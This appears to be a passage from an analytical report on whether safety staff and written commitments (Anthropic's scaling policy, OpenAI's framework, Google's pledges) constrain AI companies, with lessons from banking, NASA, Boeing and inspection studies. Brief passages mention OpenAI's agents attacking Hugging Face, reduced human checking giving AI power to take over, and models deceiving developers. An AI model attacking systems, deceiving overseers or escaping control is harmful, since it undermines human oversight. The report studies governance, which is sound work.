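| No models that people can't monitor (August 2026) | 4 | Agreement in principle from OpenAI |
| An end to Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism (October 2026) | None | Part of it |

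Staff were most successful when they pressed for their own right to speak. Companies conceded within days, and doing so cost them almost no money. These concessions may matter later if they make it easier for staff to report something worse. Staff had the least success when they objected to a source of income. Maven is the exception, but Google reversed that concession once military work became more attractive.

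Wiblin's claim is about results relative to effort, and it holds up fairly well. A handful of former employees ended OpenAI's gag on criticism, and one researcher's posts reached more people than most political campaigns. The claim would be too strong if it were about changing what the companies build. Wiblin's latest example is mixed. After people criticised a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but the new version apparently won't let states halt dangerous training.

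The table probably overstates how effective staff protests are, since it includes only those that became public. Kirsch's September disclosure, for instance, would be unknown if he hadn't gone public afterwards. The table also omits objections that succeeded privately, but those wouldn't support a case for objecting publicly.

Fear of losing staff is a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. Brookings' venture capitalist reports that executives at AI companies privately agree that their employees have power. In the strongest known use of that power, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023 and helped get Altman reinstated as chief executive after the board removed him.

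Every success in the table also came with bad press, though, and the interview studies found that bad press was the most common reason companies acted on responsible AI. Kirsch was already a senior scientist when he complained in September, so Google had as much reason to fear losing him then as in October, but it acted only when the complaint became news. This is only one case, but it suggests that scarce skills give staff little influence unless the company also expects embarrassment or a wider revolt.

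A company that fears losing cautious staff must also fear that slowing down would drive away ambitious ones. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some competitors would be delighted, because researchers who want to be at the frontier and win would rather join them. This is the best argument for acting across companies, as the July signatories did, because if every leading developer slowed down together, impatient researchers would have no faster one to join.

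### Whether the leverage lasts

All of this assumes that AI companies need their researchers, but the companies are trying to reduce that need. According to the summary of a November post in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), which discusses a METR report, Anthropic's AI is now helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago".

Automation could increase staff's leverage before reducing it. Suppose a researcher completes 10 experiments a month by herself and 20 with AI doing the routine parts. If she resigns at that stage, the company loses 20 experiments a month instead of 10, so her threat of exit, in Hirschman's terms, is twice as strong. Then the AI improves until it could complete 18 of the 20 without her. Her output hasn't changed, but the company would lose only 2 experiments a month if she left. Her leverage has fallen by nine-tenths, and she might not notice until she tried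 to use it.

Staff leverage also depends on which jobs AI takes over first. thezvi, in *AI #194*, mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern continues, companies might need human safety researchers for longer than they need the people who make models more capable. Safety staff could still lose leverage, because they have had the most influence when colleagues who worked on capabilities, such as Coxon, sided with them.

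Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI for safety work. She said that having people check everything the AI does would slow the work down, but that checking less could give the AI the power to take over. A company that checks less to work faster would also have fewer employees who know enough to object.

Employees may still have influence through what they know, even when they are easy to replace. Anthropic could replace Coxon's work on pretraining, but the public listened to him because he had seen the company from the inside. This kind of influence needs only a few people who understand what is happening and are free to talk about it. It would weaken if models stopped showing their reasoning, because employees would have less to report, or if contracts or the fear of dismissal kept them quiet.

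So staff who want lasting influence have reason to bargain while companies still need them, and to seek changes that will last after that need has gone. A Brookings author suggests that employees could elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body of employees with a formal right to advise management. A company could abolish these later, but it would have to do so openly. Google DeepMind's employees are applying the same reasoning on a smaller scale when they ask for a change to their contracts, even though an executive has already promised not to enforce the clause.

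## Written safety commitments compared with what companies did

Safety frameworks and public pledges are written promises, like contracts, but the company that makes them can usually change them without anyone else's consent.

The history of a written safety commitment shows whether the company kept to it once it became expensive or weakened it beforehand. This is one sign of whether safety work is reforming the company or legitimating it. The company's reasons for weakening a commitment matter as well as the timing.

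### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of something like a biological attack, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running unaided.

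Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It also said it would manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

Anthropic needed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more chips. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the threshold would be 100. A model that passed a test at 99 units would be tested again at 396, above the threshold but still below 600.

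A footnote in Anthropic's policy stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, but the policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe with AI.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

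### Looser terms from 2024

The promise became much weaker in October 2024, well before Anthropic dropped it. GovAI explains that version 2.0 widened the emergency exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own, arguing that its models would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic's summary of the changes said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Many people kept believing the promise was binding, and GovAI's researchers say Anthropic failed to correct them.

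Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses the company found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. One round of tests was three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. The new version of the policy then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

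Anthropic had plausible reasons for changing the rule. Frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. Decoupling theorists would point out that Anthropic loosened the rule after failing to meet it. But a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish a list of its shortfalls.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy's first demanding test came with Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. By then the rules required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

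Anthropic's safeguards included filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The company expected the required level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy. This is the company's assessment of its own rule, but the dates support it. Anthropic wrote the requirement in 2023, published plans for the safeguards in October 2024 and had them running by the time a model required them. No law required these filters at the time. Commercial interest explains part of the effort, since the safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell the model, but without the policy it could have sold the model with weaker safeguards. This is good evidence that a written rule can produce fixes to a model and get staff for security (levels 1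 and 3 of the five-level scale). It isn't evidence that the rule could stop a launch, because the safeguards were ready in time.

Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly exempted it from protecting against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revised standard exempted any sophisticated insider, meaning an employee who had or could request access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from an employee stealing the model. This may well be right, but the argument didn't depend on any test of Claude Opus 4, so the company could have made the change months earlier. The timing suggests that Anthropic examined the requirement closely only when it had to meet it.

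### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures that protect equally well; failing that, withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones if security is the problem | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
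| If competitors are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic recommends the stronger measures to the whole industry and doesn't promise to adopt them alone |
| Future safeguards | Define the next level before training models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards rise | Public goals, which Anthropic calls non-binding |
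| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

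These conditions don't cover the kind of race that worries people most. If Anthropic and three competitors were all close to building such a model and one competitor was careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not everyone would be careful. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

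### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do research on the best models.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic adds that the American government has shown little interest in safety rules, and that the security needed at the highest levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a report it cites by the research organisation RAND, protection against the most capable states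 is "currently not possible".

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted badly to the new version because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but a report that admits high risk and defends the release probably won't. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments. They argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could still have promised on its own to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals.

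They ended up more favourable to the rewrite, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also accept that the old rule gave the company an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it makes the original promise look worse. If informed observers doubted all along that Anthropic would pause, the company got credit for more than two years for a promise that might never have restrained it.

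The timing also suggests legitimation. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model did, the company would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and left only a higher one.

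But the rule that was about to apply required a document, not a pause, and Anthropic had just published a report on much the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked on AI risk for years before he joined the company. If someone like him concluded that the old rule was doing harm, the change doesn't look like a simple case of product managers defeating the safety staff. Dated drafts would show whether he reached that view before anyone expected a model to cross the threshold.

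### What the remaining threshold covers

The two promises to delay and the mandatory outside review of Anthropic's reports apply only to models that cross the higher threshold. The company had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Under the 2025 policy, a model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one, or about 1,200-fold (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Version 3.0 kept the idea of compressing two years of AI progress into one.

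In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Suppose other sources of improvement were running out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI systems doing research doubled it back to normal. AI would then account for half of all progress, and the model still would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a sudden acceleration. It may be right, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for its research before its promises to delay applied.

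Anthropic nevertheless paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer and reported a six-week delay to pretraining. The new policy did not clearly require either step. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under the old promise, so it seems to have stopped more work after dropping the promise than while it was in force. Someone who had read only the two policies would have predicted the opposite, but by that summer the breaches at three organisations and the attack on Hugging Face had made caution more attractive.

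### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

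Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks to humanity's survival. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom. Its last condition limits this, because two companies with the same clause can't each claim to be more protective than the other. But the least careful developer can still determine how low other companies can go. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 8 on some scale and a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to 4, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely rise.

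To its credit, OpenAI wrote the clause before needing it, and there is no sign that the company has used it. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra might be a Critical model, it added monitoring.

Fortune also reported criticism that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation voluntary in the same update. This change looks worse than the other because it relaxed the rules in the area where GPT-4o had come closest to a limit. The year before, persuasion was the only danger for which OpenAI had rated that model a medium risk rather than a low one. OpenAI could reply that usage policies deal with political manipulation better than tests before launch do.

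In the update, OpenAI also promised new reports on how well its safeguards work. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company can therefore add detail to its safety framework while giving people less time to apply it.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards is the commitment to watch, because the company now knows what it might lose by keeping it.

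### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI principles of 2018, written after the staff protest over Project Maven, ruled out uses including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. The pledge therefore seems to have led Google to give up a chance at the contract, though it might not have won.

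Google deleted the whole list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't exclude any particular product.

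Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon became public 14 months after the company removed its pledge. Because Google removed the pledge before the work that would have tested it, the company never had to break it openly. Its leaders may sincerely have changed their minds about national security after Russia invaded Ukraine, as many other people did. But the staff who won the pledge had no say in its removal. The pledge was very clear, so vagueness can't explain why it was removed.

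### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a different commitment, at considerable cost, in the same week that it published version 3.0. It had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

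Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. This threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as the contract itself. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued the government in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted legally.

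The government was pressing Anthropic to agree, so outside pressure can't explain the refusal. Commercial interest explains only part of it. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other sales, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, but Amodei could not have counted on new customers to make up for a government blacklisting.

It is much less clear that internal safety work caused the refusal. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company's own testers could have supplied the evidence for that. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties, which model testing could not settle. He had written about AI and authoritarian power long before the dispute. No public document shows a safety team recommending the refusal or leaders hesitating until staff persuaded them. Leaders'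 earlier convictions are enough to explain the refusal, so on the public evidence it fails the test of influence.

Staff could still have mattered in two ways. Policy employees may have written the usage limits years earlier, when leaders had no strong view about the details. Amodei may also have expected resignations if he gave in, since many employees had joined because of the company's reputation. Internal emails from that week might show whether he discussed that risk. A company can evidently keep a costly promise because its founders believe in it, but outsiders then depend on the founders staying in charge and not changing their minds.

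### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes grades that compare AI developers' safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire, which some companies didn't answer. Eight independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

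| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. This is hard to see in an average grade, because good marks for publishing policies can offset a low mark for having no such plan.

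The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose. They also show that competition hasn't made companies equally careless, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that the market makes them all behave alike. But the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it chose the indicators and the experts. Companies that publish more give graders more to reward, and a low grade can result from disclosing little as well as from bad practice.

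That edition appeared before Anthropic's rewrite and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had one of the two best grades, but seven months later it wasn't monitoring every test in which its models could use tools. An outsider could hardly have learned this from reading its framework.

### From the text to daily practice

A framework can require a safety review before a launch, but outsiders can't tell from it how long the reviewers had or whether a manager asked them to soften their conclusion. Public reports can omit these details too when the company chooses what to include. Outsiders depend on the company's own disclosures, which is how they learned that in 2024 Anthropic tested a model three days late.

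Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received and signed a report, but would not have to judge whether he should have signed it. Under version 3.0, outside experts must examine the reasoning in a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request such a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

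Employees can compare what the company writes with what happens at work. Under Version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance got the complete Risk Reports. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 people and gave the rest a version with minimal redactions, because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Anthropic says it won't use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. They must still protect confidential information, so an employee who noticed that a report didn't match practice might be free to say so but not to publish the passage that proves it.

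## Evidence from banking, aviation and factory inspection

Outsiders can seldom compare an AI company's framework with its daily practice, and the oldest of these frameworks dates only from 2023. Banks, aircraft makers and factories have employed risk and safety staff for much longer. Researchers can also measure failures in these industries, such as bad loans, injuries and smoke from a chimney. Studies of these industries can therefore test whether internal staff or outside inspectors reduce harm, which interviews and case histories can't do.

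### Banks with powerful risk officers

A bank's risk managers do a job much like a safety team's. They estimate how much the bank could lose and try to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses reward bets that pay well for years and then fail badly. Many banks put a chief risk officer in charge of this work. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave this officer more power took less risk.

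They studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts about a bank:

- whether it has a chief risk officer;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether that person is among its five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's;
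- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). That fall averaged 4.7%. When the study compared each bank with itself in other years, a rise of one standard deviation in the score (a typical gap between a bank and the average) went with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Comparing different banks with one another showed a smaller difference, 5.4%.

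The score also predicted how banks did in the financial crisis. Banks with scores one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for differences between the very largest banks and the rest.

The risk officers may not have caused the lower risk. A bank with cautious directors would lend carefully and also hire a strong risk officer, so it would do well in a crisis even if nobody listened to the officer. But a bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a strong officer as protection, which would make strong officers look less useful than they are.

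Russia's 1998 financial crisis gave some evidence on which bias was more common. Banks whose share prices fell most that year had weaker risk functions over the next decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that aggressive banks stay aggressive and keep weak risk officers.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent culture, but not the effect of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. After a scare, a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which a change in the bank's own attitude can't affect. Tail risk was still lower where the predicted score was higher. The method would mislead if something else, such as closer attention from supervisors,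 had led banks of that size to both strengthen their risk officers and lower their risk. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

The same problem affects any comparison between AI companies. If Anthropic has influential safety staff and fewer accidents than a competitor, its founders' caution could explain both. The banking researchers had 16 years of records on 72 banks, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

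### Risk officers required by law

A law that makes reluctant banks appoint a risk officer gives a cleaner test, because those banks didn't choose one out of caution. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a separate risk committee of the board. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with similar-sized banks that already complied.

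Fourteen banks had to create a risk committee, and 38 already had one. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but slightly more at the banks that already had a committee. There was also no significant difference between banks just above the $10 billion line and banks just below it.

Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer. The volatility of their share prices rose by 23% of the typical level, relative to 19 comparison banks. One or two unusual banks could have produced that result, and it was no longer statistically significant when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. They couldn't compare banks just above and below the $50 billion line because so few were near it. Their final version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that the committee or the officer affected risk.

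Fourteen banks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The comparison banks had also become riskier during the crisis than the banks that had to change, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. This could hide an improvement in the other group.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if the officer's power matters more than whether the job exists. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured rank, pay and board activity, whereas the law required a post and a committee. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer on their broad definition, but even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created the post without giving it any power, which would be symbolic compliance. Banks did write more about risk, using the word an average of 170 times in their annual filings in 2005 and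 322 times in 2015.

A law that requires AI developers to have a safety team and a published framework could fail in the same way. Lawmakers would have a better chance of changing companies' decisions if they also specified what the team can stop and who can overrule it.

*The Hazards of Expert Control*, by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), reached a more worrying conclusion from the records of 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something such as an interest rate). Pernell gave two reasons in an account published by the University of Toronto. Risk experts had won their positions by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk, so they favoured derivatives. Other managers relaxed because they thought someone else was now dealing with risk.

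But a bank might have hired a risk officer because it was already planning to expand in derivatives, in which case the officer didn't cause the expansion. Both of Pernell's explanations are still plausible at AI companies. Kate, the ethics worker who promised engineers a better product, won acceptance in much the same way. An engineer who knows that a safety team will test the model may check her own work less carefully.

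The risk officer's power also depended on who ran the bank. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) used the same risk management score to study changes of chief executive. They classed some executives as materialistic based on the luxury property they owned. A bank's score fell significantly after a materialistic chief executive replaced one who wasn't, and it rose after the opposite change. Reformers at an AI company who depend on a sympathetic chief executive can likewise expect to lose influence if a less sympathetic one takes over.

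Boards may offer some protection against this. When Ellul and Yerramilli split their score in two, the quality of the board's oversight accounted for most of the link with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis. The officer's relative pay accounted for the link with profits. Over the longer period, neither part alone was significantly linked to a bank's tail risk when they compared each bank with itself. *Risk governance*, a later study of US banks, found that banks performed significantly better if their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept. These banks adopted the practices after regulators had intervened, so the result doesn't show what boards would do without a regulator.

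### Safety engineers at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to accept these strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the accident on NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

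NASA had safety staff throughout the shuttle programme. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they undermined oversight by not speaking up, and so failed to provide the "checks and balances" that were their purpose. The programme funded them, and its managers were also responsible for its schedule and costs. Those costs were under pressure because NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reports in Flight International. When engineers asked for pictures of the orbiting shuttle's damaged wing, managers didn't obtain them. The engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

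NASA later wrote that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board sought to fix both problems. In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, the board called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It also wanted a safety organisation with direct authority over safety staff at every level. Money for both bodies would come from outside the shuttle programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist these changes.

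An AI company that followed this advice would give one group control of its capability thresholds and all exceptions to them, and would give that group no responsibility for launches. Anthropic's 2025 rule counted a model as dangerous until the company showed otherwise, which put the burden of proof where the board wanted it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls short of the board's standard because it can only advise on releases.

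The board's report is a detailed account of one disaster, written by people who knew how it had ended. It can show how warnings got lost, but not how many organisations with equally weak safety staff never had an accident. We also can't tell from later flights whether the reforms worked. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 for each flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%.

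### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new design. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. A design needs these employees' signatures, which gives them a power that NASA's safety staff lacked.

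Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A US House committee investigation reported in September 2020 that, in several cases, Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had not passed important safety information on to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

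The committee thought the arrangement created a conflict of interest because Boeing chose, paid and supervised these employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed the manufacturers' engineers who did this work, and they reported to the agency. A law passed in December 2020 restored part of that system by requiring the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects.

The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. But Boeing's case weakens the assumption that requiring internal safety staff to sign off is enough to give them power, because the person who has to sign may also want a promotion from the manager waiting for the signature.

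An outside regulator wasn't enough by itself, since the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. Governments that want to check frontier AI models will be even shorter of experts than the FAA was, so they will be tempted to let developers' employees do the checking. Boeing's record suggests that governments should at least choose those employees and let them report to the government without going through their company managers.

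### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires heavily polluting plants to have regular environmental audits. Each plant used to choose and pay its own private auditor. An auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system and changed the rules for the others:

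1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. A second team returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

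This is the strongest study here of what happens when a company pays its own examiner. The plants under the new rules were chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to their having more cautious managers. An independent team measured the pollution, so the result didn't depend on the auditors' reports. However, the researchers changed several things at once, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the change in payment from that of the repeat measurements. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could punish plants, and honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had lacked that power.

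Most of this could apply to AI developers, who usually choose the outside evaluators that test their models and set the terms. A central fund could pay the evaluators, and a second group could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same model. But evaluators also need access to models and staff, so a developer with no control over the fee could still punish a strict evaluator by answering its questions slowly.

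A model's abilities are also harder to measure than smoke. Two honest teams with good instruments should get nearly the same reading from a chimney, but they may get very different results when testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because one team is better at drawing out what the model can do. A repeat test would catch some dishonest evaluators, but it would also penalise some who were only less skilled, or more skilled, than the team checking them. Random assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors, and few groups can test a frontier model well.

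### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

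Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries than the uninspected ones and 26% lower injury costs. The average injury therefore cost about 19% less (0.74 / 0.91 ≈ 0.81). This may mean that inspections prevented serious injuries in particular, though a few very expensive claims can change the average a lot. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

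Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers of a larger federal programme, which sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Inspected workplaces had about 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a result similar to that of the first study. Such close agreement between two studies with random selection is unusual in research on regulation.

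These inspections were ordinary visits by officials who could issue fines. They apparently changed what happened after the inspectors left, even though employers already had commercial reasons to avoid injuries. This goes against the idea that a company's own interest in safety makes outside checks unnecessary.

Factory inspectors know what to look for, such as a missing guard on a saw. The same is true of parts of AI safety. An inspector could check whether a test finished before a launch, whether the company monitored every environment in which its models could use tools, or how many people could copy a model's weights. A competent inspector might have found the gap that existed in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has a comparable checklist for deciding whether a model will deceive its developers next year, so we can infer little about that from the California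 result.

### When voluntary commitments work

The studies of inspection treat internal staff and outside officials separately, although in most industries they work at the same time. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined both together at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to look for and report their own violations, and Short and Toffel examined which of these then improved.

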